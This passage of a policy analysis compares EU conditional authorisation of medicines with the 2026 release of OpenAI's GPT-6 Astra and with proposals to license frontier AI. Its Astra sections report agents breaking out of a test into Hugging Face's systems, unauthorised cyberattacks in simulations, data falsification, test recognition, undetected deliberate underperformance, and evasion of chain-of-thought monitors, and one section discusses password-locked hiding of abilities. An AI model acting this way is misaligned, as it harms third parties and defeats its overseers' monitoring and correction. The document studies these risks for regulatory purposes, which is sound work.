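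Davis and colleagues noted that doctors often keep prescribing drugs despite official warnings, and are slow to give up treatments that large trials have discredited. BEUC's representative at the workshop cited an OECD finding that a third of medicines are prescribed wrongly. The EMA admitted to "disappointing experiences in the past" but said well-planned restrictions could work. It cited two recent studies, which Davis and colleagues dismissed as relatively small surveys.

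Eichler and colleagues conceded that regulators have only limited means of controlling prescriptions. Payers have more, since they can require doctors to get permission before prescribing, check prescriptions afterwards or pay only when a specialist prescribes the drug. Eichler and colleagues suggested starting with diseases that only a few specialist centres treat. This is sensible, since a hospital that gives a gene therapy to ten patients a year can check that each one qualifies. Checking would be much harder for a pill that any doctor can prescribe. The EMA's plan therefore depended on payers to enforce limits that the agency could not enforce itself, but payers were divided. Ad Schuurman, who represented them at the workshop, said that a third saw no need for anything new, a third didn't know and a third were thinking about how to do things differently.

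### What happens to the price

Payers worried that they would have to keep paying a high price for a drug that turned out to work less well than expected. Suppose a health system agrees to pay €60,000 per patient for Exemplib because early results suggest four extra months of life, and the randomised trial then shows only one month. The company has no obligation to lower its price. The health system can stop paying, but that would take the drug away from dying patients who believe it works.

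One solution is to tie the price to the results in a contract signed before the first patient is treated. If the contract makes the price proportional to the benefit, the price falls to €15,000 when the trial results come out. Ermisch and colleagues wanted payers and companies to agree on such exit strategies in advance, including price cuts, rebates and an end to reimbursement. They also asked who would pay for collecting the data, since following individual patients is expensive.

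Eichler and colleagues largely agreed. They wrote that payers could fully accept the idea only if governments were willing to stop paying for a disappointing drug, or if flexible prices were in place beforehand. They acknowledged that flexible prices had few precedents. At the workshop, Eichler accepted the need for an exit strategy, which some called "adaptive disengagement". The EMA could not supply one, because it has no power over prices. According to Ermisch and colleagues, the agency's final report left payment agreements and ways of leaving an adaptive pathway unresolved.

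In *Adaptive pathways* (2016), Prescrire made the more basic objection that the main barrier to new drugs was their price, not the time regulators took to assess them. If so, earlier approval would do little for patients whose health systems could not afford the drug.

### Whether companies would finish the studies

Once a drug is on sale, a confirmatory study can cost the company its income from that drug. Health Action International's *Adaptive licensing or adaptive pathways* warned that companies often fail to honour commitments made at approval, and that many people could take a harmful drug before it left the market. Evert Jan van Lente, of the German insurance federation AOK, wanted clear sanctions for companies that did not comply.

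The EMA rejected the claim that companies ignore their commitments. The plan for each medicine would be legally binding on the company, and an EMA-led study had found that compliance was generally very good. Eichler thought a company was more likely to finish its study and get a bad result. The record of conditional authorisation gives each side some support, because companies often miss their original deadlines but usually fulfil their commitments eventually.

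Davis and colleagues also cited bedaquiline, a drug for resistant tuberculosis, as a case where the timetable itself was the problem. The EU approved it in 2014 on a surrogate endpoint, although trial data suggested a fivefold increase in the risk of death. The company had until 2022 to report a study of the drug's long-term effect on deaths.

Staged approval gives companies an incentive to finish their studies that an ordinary conditional authorisation lacks. If Exemplib's company may sell to only 300 patients a year, it needs good evidence on the other 1,700 to reach the rest of its market. But if doctors prescribe the drug to those patients anyway, the company already has the sales, and a trial can only put those sales at risk. The incentive therefore depends on confining early use to the approved group, which was the part of the plan the EMA was least able to guarantee.

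### What became of the idea

The EMA kept accepting proposals after the pilot, despite calls to wait for better evidence on real-world data, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Defends Adaptive Pathways Against Fresh Attack Following Pilot Report*. The agency moved the discussions into its existing joint advice with HTA bodies and offered companies an extra preparatory meeting. After the workshop, the EMA and the Commission said they would look for ways to use the lessons within the existing system. Adaptive pathways never became a separate type of authorisation, and PRIME, launched during the pilot, became the EMA's main scheme for early support.

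Parts of the idea survive in the 2026 reform. It will let the Commission conditionally approve a new use of an authorised medicine, so a company will be able to start with one group of patients and add others on incomplete data, much as Eichler and his colleagues proposed. The reform also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops a medicine under special rules and close supervision. DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by the Commission's health department, describes them as a "strictly controlled environment" for therapies that existing law did not foresee.

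A sandbox is for products that the existing rules don't fit, whereas adaptive pathways kept those rules and changed when the evidence would arrive. Exemplib could have joined the pilot but would not need a sandbox, because the ordinary rules suit a conventional cancer drug. Under the Commission's 2023 proposal, a sandbox is available only if the company cannot develop the medicine within the normal requirements. A medicine developed in a sandbox still needs a marketing authorisation, which at first can last no longer than the sandbox.

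Lessons from a sandbox can also lead to permanent rules, which the reform calls "adapted frameworks", for a whole class of products. The Commission plans the first adapted framework for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. The sandbox articles apply as soon as the regulation enters into force, two years before most of the reform, but the Commission must also adopt detailed rules on how a sandbox will operate.

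## The release of GPT-6 Astra and the law that applied to it

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released a frontier AI model called GPT-6 Astra. Less than four weeks earlier, it had announced that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. In the meantime OpenAI decided what evidence it needed, assessed it and chose who would get the model first, and it did not need a public authority's approval at any point.

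### From the warning to the release

OpenAI was already dealing with an accident. In July, AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks by themselves, broke out of one of its internal cybersecurity tests. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra was not involved. Later that month, OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. A rule that required approval only before release would not have covered these tests. For medicines, the EU closes this gap by requiring separate permission for clinical trials.

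OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this part of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

The warning about Astra came on 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. That term comes from its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities that OpenAI wrote for itself and first published in December 2023. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

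- it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop ways to exploit them, without human intervention
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal

Without waiting for proof, OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could act through software tools. The EMA had likewise acted on Lartruvo before its full review. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned training run, which was for future versions of Astra. The company restarted that run on 28 August.

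In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI declined to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), then released the model two days later.

OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cybersecurity work, and planned to release it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend some of these functions to more security professionals through a restricted tier called Daybreak Blue.

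All these users have the same model, but with different safeguards. Security professionals sometimes need to write a small program to prove that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such programs with the ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

This restriction is a bit like authorising a medicine for a narrow group of patients. In one respect it works better, because OpenAI's software can refuse a request, while the EMA cannot stop a doctor from prescribing Exemplib to the wrong patient. However, the restriction depends on how well the software works, and someone who steals a security professional's account may get past it.

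### What OpenAI knew on 3 September

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long report on its tests of the model, alongside the release. It is the nearest equivalent to the EMA's public assessment reports, except that the company selling the product wrote it.

The evidence that Astra was dangerous was fairly strong. OpenAI's experts asked it to break into a widely used web browser without their help, and it succeeded after 29 hours. They then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult tasks, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. Its results do not quite agree with OpenAI's, and OpenAI chose the more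 serious classification, even though that meant more work and a later release.

The company also had to show that its safeguards would stop people from misusing these abilities. One test used "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The rest worked on the model itself, but OpenAI adds filters when it sells access. Four private firms tested the model with its filters and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks, which it then tried to block.

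#### Would Astra behave?

A model can also do harm when nobody asks it to, as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI therefore built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the incident. Each task offered a tempting shortcut, which was to attack a poorly protected system without permission. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the system in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

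OpenAI then replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next step. A monitoring program flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned, meaning that a reasonable user would not have expected the action and would strongly object to it, as with deleting someone's data without asking. It flagged no responses from either model in the worst category, where the action forms part of a broader harmful plan.

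Astra's true rate may well be zero, but a test that found no cases in 54,218 tasks cannot establish that. By the rule of three, which the COVID-19 vaccine trials illustrated, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000. If customers gave Astra 10 million tasks a day, that rate would produce about 550 cases daily. The estimate assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that customers' tasks resemble those of OpenAI's staff.

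Most of these tests compare Astra with Sol, which is a low standard because Sol attacked forbidden systems in more than half of the tests designed to tempt it. Astra is also much better at cyberattacks. If it misbehaved half as often as Sol but did ten times as much damage each time, the total harm would be five times as great.

Astra can also often tell when it is being tested. In the replayed tasks, its written reasoning showed signs of this 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI models, saw such signs in about half of its samples when Astra reasoned for longest. A drug cannot recognise a trial and act differently in it, so tumour shrinkage in a study is a real effect. But if a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is much weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

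Apollo had three days to test Astra. It found that the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, against 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised the tests.

#### A weaker instrument for follow-up

OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch what its tests miss. Its monitors read the model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem, as well as its actions. In *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, OpenAI admitted that this monitoring had become less reliable. Astra left less incriminating information in its reasoning than Sol and had much more control over what it wrote there. In one set of tests, researchers asked the models to follow rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning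 of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%.

When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage the researchers had requested. OpenAI found it somewhat reassuring that Astra was following instructions and that it broke safety rules less often than Sol in ordinary tests. A specialised monitor with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning also caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI had identified the problem but released the model before it knew how to solve it.

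### What arrived after the release

OpenAI provided some of the later evidence. On 9 September it revised the system card to explain how its tests related to Astra's training and to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected some scores on medical questions because it had set up the original tests wrongly. It also published results from updated versions of several tests of the model's behaviour.

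On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that Astra attempted unauthorised cyberattacks in simulated tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had tested the model before its release, and the original system card contained an early version of the result.

Astra behaved much better than Sol in OpenAI's test but worse in AISI's. This may be because Astra had learned to avoid situations like the Hugging Face incident but not the one AISI constructed. AISI's result has weaknesses, because the model may have realised that the targets were not real, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. Neither test establishes how Astra behaves in ordinary use, but together they show that a good score on one test of obedience does not establish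 that a model is obedient in general.

AISI published further tests on 1 December, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models had to break into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while Sol never did. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that this did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, partly because AISI had again disabled the safeguards.

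This result supports OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical, but it came three months after the release. By then OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested alongside the original. If Astra had been a medicine with conditional authorisation, a committee would have had to consider such evidence at a scheduled review. Instead, OpenAI could decide for itself whether the new results called for any change.

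### How the release compares with a conditional authorisation

| | Conditional authorisation of a medicine | Release of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed the evidence | The CHMP, on data from the company | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, on data mostly from OpenAI |
| Who made the decision | The European Commission | OpenAI's leadership |
| What the public could read | The EMA's assessment, with the names of any dissenters | OpenAI's system card, including summaries of outside tests |
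| What the company owed afterwards | Specific obligations, each for an identified study or piece of evidence | General promises to keep testing, monitoring and publishing |
| Dates | A due date for each obligation and a yearly renewal | None |
| Who could end it | The European Commission | OpenAI, and in the EU also the Commission under the AI Act |

In both of the first two rows, a group of specialists makes a recommendation and a higher body decides. In OpenAI's case, both belong to the company that earns money from the release. The specialists may be as capable and conscientious as those on the CHMP, but they cannot refuse the company as an outside authority can. They also worked from a confidential report on the safeguards, and the public saw a summary of it. OpenAI had good reason to withhold some of the report, since the details could help attackers, but a regulator could have read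 all of it without publishing it.

OpenAI's promises about follow-up are much vaguer than specific obligations. In the most important one, it wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well. It did not say what the limit was, and promised only to share more about its approach "in the coming months". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a future model has crossed the limit. With Comirnaty, anyone could check each obligation against its published due date.

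OpenAI has better means of follow-up than a drug company, which relies on doctors to notice and report side effects. It monitors Astra while customers use it to carry out tasks and can often stop a suspicious task automatically. However, a harmful action may happen before the monitor reacts, and OpenAI cannot automatically pause some tasks that developers run through their own software. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its internal work adds about 20% to the computing power that work requires. The results of monitoring go to OpenAI and sometimes to the customer concerned, whereas the maker of a conditionally authorised medicine has to send regular safety reports to the authorities.

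### What the EU could do

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It imposes extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", a category defined as models with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this category, and Astra almost certainly does.

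The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, protect it against theft, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and none requires the developer to get permission before release.

OpenAI has signed a voluntary code of practice that adds detail to the law. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards when they place the model on the market. For their most capable models, they must normally update the report at least every six months. These updates are the closest equivalent in current AI practice to the interim reports on a conditionally authorised medicine. The AI Office can question the report, but sales can begin without its approval.

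The Commission has had powers to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's release. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

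These considerable powers let the Commission hold developers of frontier models to account, contrary to the common view that they answer only to themselves. Before it orders any measures, the Commission may also open a dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision. OpenAI's promise to set a limit on the loss of monitoring could in principle become enforceable in this way.

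The main difference from medicines is that the burden of proof falls on the regulator. Exemplib's company has to persuade the CHMP before it can sell the drug, and again at each renewal. A developer can release a frontier model without such approval, and the Commission then has to find a problem, gather evidence and justify its response. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was for Ocaliva, because whoever bears the burden of proof then loses. Evidence on AI models is often just as inconclusive, as it was in the conflicting tests of Astra.

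One provision of the Act does allow early use on incomplete evidence. Ordinarily, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that ranks emergency calls by urgency, must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A national authority can allow a specific system to be used before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. After an earthquake, for example, it might let an ambulance service immediately start using a new call-ranking system. The permission lasts for a limited period, and the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay.

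This resembles a conditional authorisation, but it is an emergency exception for particular systems in one country. It does not apply to general-purpose models like Astra, because they need no assessment by an authority before release. A 2026 amendment also postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so the exception has little practical use before then.

### American measures

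The United States has no comparable federal power over releases. On 29 September, almost four weeks after Astra came out, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and breaking it carries no legal penalty.

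Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that ignores its own framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, may therefore be breaking the law. But the company still writes the framework, and $1 million is a trivial sum for OpenAI. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

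Illinois has adopted a law on audits. One weakness of the Astra release was that outsiders could not verify most of what OpenAI reported, and an audit by an independent firm can address this. Auditors can establish whether a company followed its own procedures, but they do not decide whether those procedures were strict enough or whether the model should be on sale. The CHMP answers those questions for a medicine.

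### How a voluntary commitment can change

OpenAI kept to its framework in August, at what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. This is evidence that a voluntary policy can restrain a company. But a company can also rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did earlier that year.

Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate for them. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

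Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence over how the technology develops. The new policy replaces the old promise with published safety plans and regular reports on risk.

The argument is partly reasonable, since a pause that only sends customers to a less careful rival could do more harm than good. But the argument would excuse any company in a close race, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Exemplib's company could not drop its confirmatory study even if a competitor skipped one, because the same law binds both. That is one reason some people want governments to require approval for frontier models.

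OpenAI also plans to revise its Preparedness Framework. The changes it described in August would make the policy stricter by covering training as well as release, but a later revision could loosen it. Under California's law, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need the state's consent.

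## Proposals to require approval of frontier AI

A government could forbid the release of a frontier model until a public authority has approved it, rather than rely on the company's promises. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested this to the US Senate in May 2023. He wanted a new agency that would license work on AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, and independent experts would audit the companies. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences that would require developers to test models before release and report harmful incidents.

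Critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson immediately objected that licensing was a recipe for "technological stagnation" and would make the United States lose its lead. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, collects statements from both sides. By July 2024 the institute thought that mandatory approval before release was still far off, because Congress was divided and technology investors were campaigning for deregulation. When OpenAI released Astra two years later, neither the United States nor the EU required approval.

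### What approval adds to testing

Most of this debate takes the American FDA as its model. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this model "approval regulation": a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They count the EMA among the agencies that work this way.

The testing and the veto depend on each other. Without the veto, a company can publish a worrying test result and release the product anyway. The authority, in turn, may have little evidence for its decision if the law doesn't require tests.

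Together they produce evidence that companies would not otherwise gather, because a regulator usually wants more proof than a company does. Exemplib's company might be willing to sell its drug on the results of its first, small trial, but it plans the larger one because the CHMP will ask for it. Most of the cost of approval therefore comes from the tests rather than the agency's own work.

Companies also have to think about their next product. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn most from their newest medicines, so they have a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust. This incentive could be strong in AI too, where new models soon overtake old ones.

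The AI Now Institute adds that the FDA's demands created a field of expertise. Before the agency existed, companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked. Developers of AI models might likewise learn more about their products if they had to do so before selling them.

### Where models differ from medicines

Carpenter and Ezell do not recommend approval regulation for AI. They think the conditions that make it work for medicines may not yet exist, though they could develop.

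One difficulty is deciding what the product is. Every box of Exemplib contains the same molecule, so reports from thousands of patients are all evidence about the same drug. An AI model, however, keeps changing. Its developer may train it further on new examples, and other companies may build software around it that lets it do more. Requiring approval for every change would give the regulator more applications than it could handle, but requiring it for none would let a company get a harmless version approved and then sell a dangerous one. Evidence is also harder to combine, since an accident with one version may reveal little about another.

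Companies that build on a model complicate this further, because they may choose the safeguards and monitor the users but often know much less about the model than its developer does. A regulator might have to approve their plans as well.

Another difficulty is that a model can do harm before anyone sells it, whereas a drug that fails in trials usually goes unused. A thief can copy an unreleased model, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether large training runs or data centres should need approval too. The Hugging Face incident, which began in an internal test, is another reason to consider requiring approval before release.

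### Approval from design to use

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a detailed scheme that starts before training. The scheme borrows mainly from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

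| Phase | What the company does | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Discusses its design and reports how much computing power it plans to use | Decides whether the project needs certification |
| Before training | Applies for permission to train, with a timetable, predictions of the model's abilities, and safety and security plans | Checks the application and authorises training |
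| Training | Tests the model at agreed checkpoints and plans the final tests | Inspects the work, sets the requirements for release, and can pause training |
| Showing compliance | Runs the final tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | Repeats some of the tests, then approves or refuses release |
| After deployment | Reports incidents and helps to retest the model | Inspects the company and can fine it, or suspend or revoke the certificate |

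The predictions are the most unusual part. Suppose a company predicts that halfway through training its model will solve between 20% and 30% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and the model solves 55%. The company must then revise its later predictions. If the revised predictions are for a much more capable model, the agency requires stronger security, and in an extreme case it can stop the training. A company therefore risks a pause if it underestimates its model, and pays for security it doesn't need if it overestimates it.

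During training, the agency also writes a list of requirements for that particular model. The FAA's equivalent requirements are very specific. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. New designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. For a model, one requirement might be a maximum rate of harmful answers on a standard test. Salvador wants meeting the complete list to be enough to give high confidence that the model is ready for release.

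The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the company's tests, preferably without revealing which ones it chose. If the model fails a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, change the model or ask to release it more narrowly. The certificate states exactly how the company may use the model, and any other use is illegal.

#### Cheating

Such a scheme works only if the agency sees the real product. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with software that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not on the road. An AI developer could similarly train a model to hide its abilities unless it receives a password, or get one model approved and release another. It could also secretly use an unapproved model internally. Salvador considers unauthorised use one of the hardest problems and wants legal protection for employees who report it. A Volkswagen employee exposed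 the deception there by telling regulators the truth against his supervisors' instructions.

Aviation is a less reassuring example than Salvador suggests. He relies on the excellent safety record of American airlines, but he also describes how Boeing concealed information from the FAA while the agency was certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, but only after the crashes.

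### Models or applications

The AI Now Institute would apply the FDA's methods mainly to finished applications. A regulator can test a program that looks for tumours in X-rays, because doctors know which patients in the test had cancer, but nobody can list everything that people might do with a general-purpose model. For such models, the institute wants at least clear documentation, including of the training data, and suggests that the rules for systemic risk in finance may be a better guide than the FDA.

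It would also copy the FDA's requirement for proof that a product works. A regulator cannot judge whether benefits outweigh risks if nobody has measured the benefits, and debates about AI regulation concentrate on harm. To judge Astra as the CHMP judges a medicine, an authority would need to know both how much the model helps its users and how capable it is of breaking into a computer network.

Salvador replies that rules for applications come too late and leave gaps. Someone can steal a model before any application exists, and a developer can use it internally without selling anything. The regulator of an application may also lack the access needed to judge the underlying model. The Hugging Face incident supports him on internal use. But his reply does not answer the institute's point that a general-purpose model has too many possible harms to list. A government could regulate both applications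 and models, with familiar tests for the X-ray program and separate rules for the model underneath.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already argued for applying the FDA's approach to general-purpose models. In its *Safe Before Sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop emphasised the FDA's powers beyond refusing a product. The agency can inspect a company's data and systems at will, requires companies to report incidents to a central registry, and reviews new data on approved drugs every six to twelve months.

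### Objections to licensing

#### It may protect large companies

A long approval process takes a larger share of a small company's income than of a large company's. Established companies may therefore welcome licensing, which is a reason for some caution about Altman's proposal. Microsoft also lobbied for licences, and the AI Now Institute asked whether licences would favour companies already in the market.

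Salvador thinks this problem is easy to solve. In 2024, a model capable enough to need certification cost more than $150 million to train, so few small companies would be affected, and the government could subsidise those that were.

This answer depends on the threshold, which Salvador considers a serious problem. According to figures he cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would need an eighth as many two years later, so it would escape certification despite being just as dangerous. If the agency lowers the threshold to cover such models, it will also cover smaller companies. Even if the threshold stays the same, cheaper chips will let more companies reach it.

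Salvador suggests lighter duties for less risky models, which would help small companies. But extra support does not always reach them, as the first years of PRIME showed.

#### The regulator may know less than the companies

An AI agency would have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. In the United States, only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government, according to Salvador. For comparison, the FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, scientists, pilots and other specialists. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while nobody supervised AI developers in comparable depth.

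An AI agency would need far fewer people than that, because only a handful of companies train the largest models. It could also hire academics for particular cases. Over time it would learn things that no single company knows, since it would see confidential results from all of them.

The UK AI Security Institute gives some evidence that a public body can do this work. Its tests of Astra found a kind of unauthorised attack that OpenAI's own test had not produced. However, testing a model is easier than deciding whether a company may sell it, because a refusal has to withstand legal as well as technical challenges from the company.

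#### Other countries may not follow

If one country requires approval, developers may move to another. Carpenter and Ezell worry about this more for AI than for medicines, because harm from a model can spread easily. Few Europeans will take Exemplib if the EU refuses to approve it, but a criminal abroad can still use a refused model to attack a European hospital.

A law can at least apply to developers wherever they are based, as the AI Act does, so that they cannot avoid approval by moving abroad. Strict rules are also not always relaxed to match lax ones. European drug regulators once accepted weaker evidence than the FDA did, but they moved towards the American standard. Neither point helps with a foreign developer that has no interest in the European market.

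American critics worry more that approval would slow their own companies and let China overtake them. Salvador takes this seriously but has no complete answer. He notes that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, so regulators can become faster. But even 11 months would be very long for a frontier model. OpenAI had a successor to Astra within three months of releasing it. Salvador's scheme saves time by doing much of the planning while the model is still in training. It would also make models harder to steal, which matters for staying ahead of a rival.

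#### Nobody agrees on what a safe model is

The most serious objection may be that the worst harms from AI may have no past cases to count. The FDA and the EMA usually know which harms to look for. Doctors know that drugs can damage the liver, and can count how often Exemplib does so. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish dangers whose probability nobody can estimate from dangers that nobody has thought of. Testers tend to look for harms they can already imagine. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the official stress tests of the large American mortgage companies did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

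Salvador admits that his scheme needs better tests than existed in 2024 and that a list of very precise requirements can create an illusion of safety. He suggests starting with broad principles and adding precise rules as the agency learns.

The history of drug regulation gives this approach some support, because both the tests and the law improved with experience. A 1906 law allowed the American government to remove dangerous medicines only after they were on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine that it had checked for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it also required evidence that drugs work.

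Carpenter (2024) suggested in an early draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that rules for AI may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make them less risky to try. But the experience regulators learn from could be a disaster, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that the most catastrophic risks may call for strict rules from the start.

Developers don't have an agreed test either, so the lack of one is not a good reason to leave the decision to them. OpenAI had to use the same uncertain evidence that a regulator would have seen to decide whether Astra was safe enough. Requiring approval would change who makes that judgement and who has to prove the case, but it would not make the judgement reliable. The public might also trust an official certificate more than the evidence justified.

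Some opponents of licensing would rather let injured people sue. Salvador answers that negligence is hard to prove when nobody fully understands the product, and that the damage could exceed the company's assets. A government can require approval and still allow lawsuits, as it does when patients bring claims against the makers of approved drugs.

### What the proposals require after approval

Salvador's scheme comes closest to a conditional authorisation, but mostly in the phase before release. The company uses predictions to get permission to train, must produce evidence at agreed checkpoints, and may have to stop if the results are worrying. The CHMP uses interim reports to follow a confirmatory study in a similar way.

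The resemblance weakens once the company has its certificate. The agency keeps testing and inspecting, but the company does not have to submit a specific missing study by a set date. The certificate also does not expire. Salvador thinks regular renewal is unnecessary because AI advances quickly, presumably since a newer model will soon replace the old one. But customers may go on using an old model for years, and new software can make it more capable than it was when the agency approved it. Without a renewal date, the agency has to find a reason to act.

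Altman's proposed licence could be revoked, but he did not suggest that it expire. Blumenthal and Hawley's licences would depend on the developer maintaining certain safety programmes, which is a continuing duty rather than a deadline for supplying missing evidence. The AI Now Institute recognises that the FDA's power drops sharply once a product is on sale, but its summary does not include expiring approval among the lessons.

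Carpenter and Ezell do not propose conditional approval for AI, but they mention that the FDA learned over time to use surrogate endpoints. They also cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments (31%) to do further research. This gives reason to doubt that developers allowed to release AI models first would collect the evidence afterwards. However, the figure covers follow-up commitments in general, and most of those drugs did not have an approval that would lapse if the company failed to do the research.

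## What a conditional authorisation for frontier AI would require

Most proposals to license frontier AI focus on the decision before release. A conditional authorisation would also specify what the developer must do afterwards and what happens if it fails to do so. It would need a defined product, a minimum finding before release, confirmatory studies with pass marks, access for outside evaluators, an expiry date, adequate penalties and a workable way to withdraw the model. The medicine cases show why each requirement matters, but each would work differently for AI models.

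Modela, a model invented for this example, writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. Early tests suggest that it is good at finding security flaws. Its developer wants to sell it across the EU.

### A defined product

Comirnaty's maker had to show that its commercial vaccine was comparable to the one in the trial. Developers keep adjusting AI models after release, so the question of whether the current version is comparable to the one tested comes up constantly.

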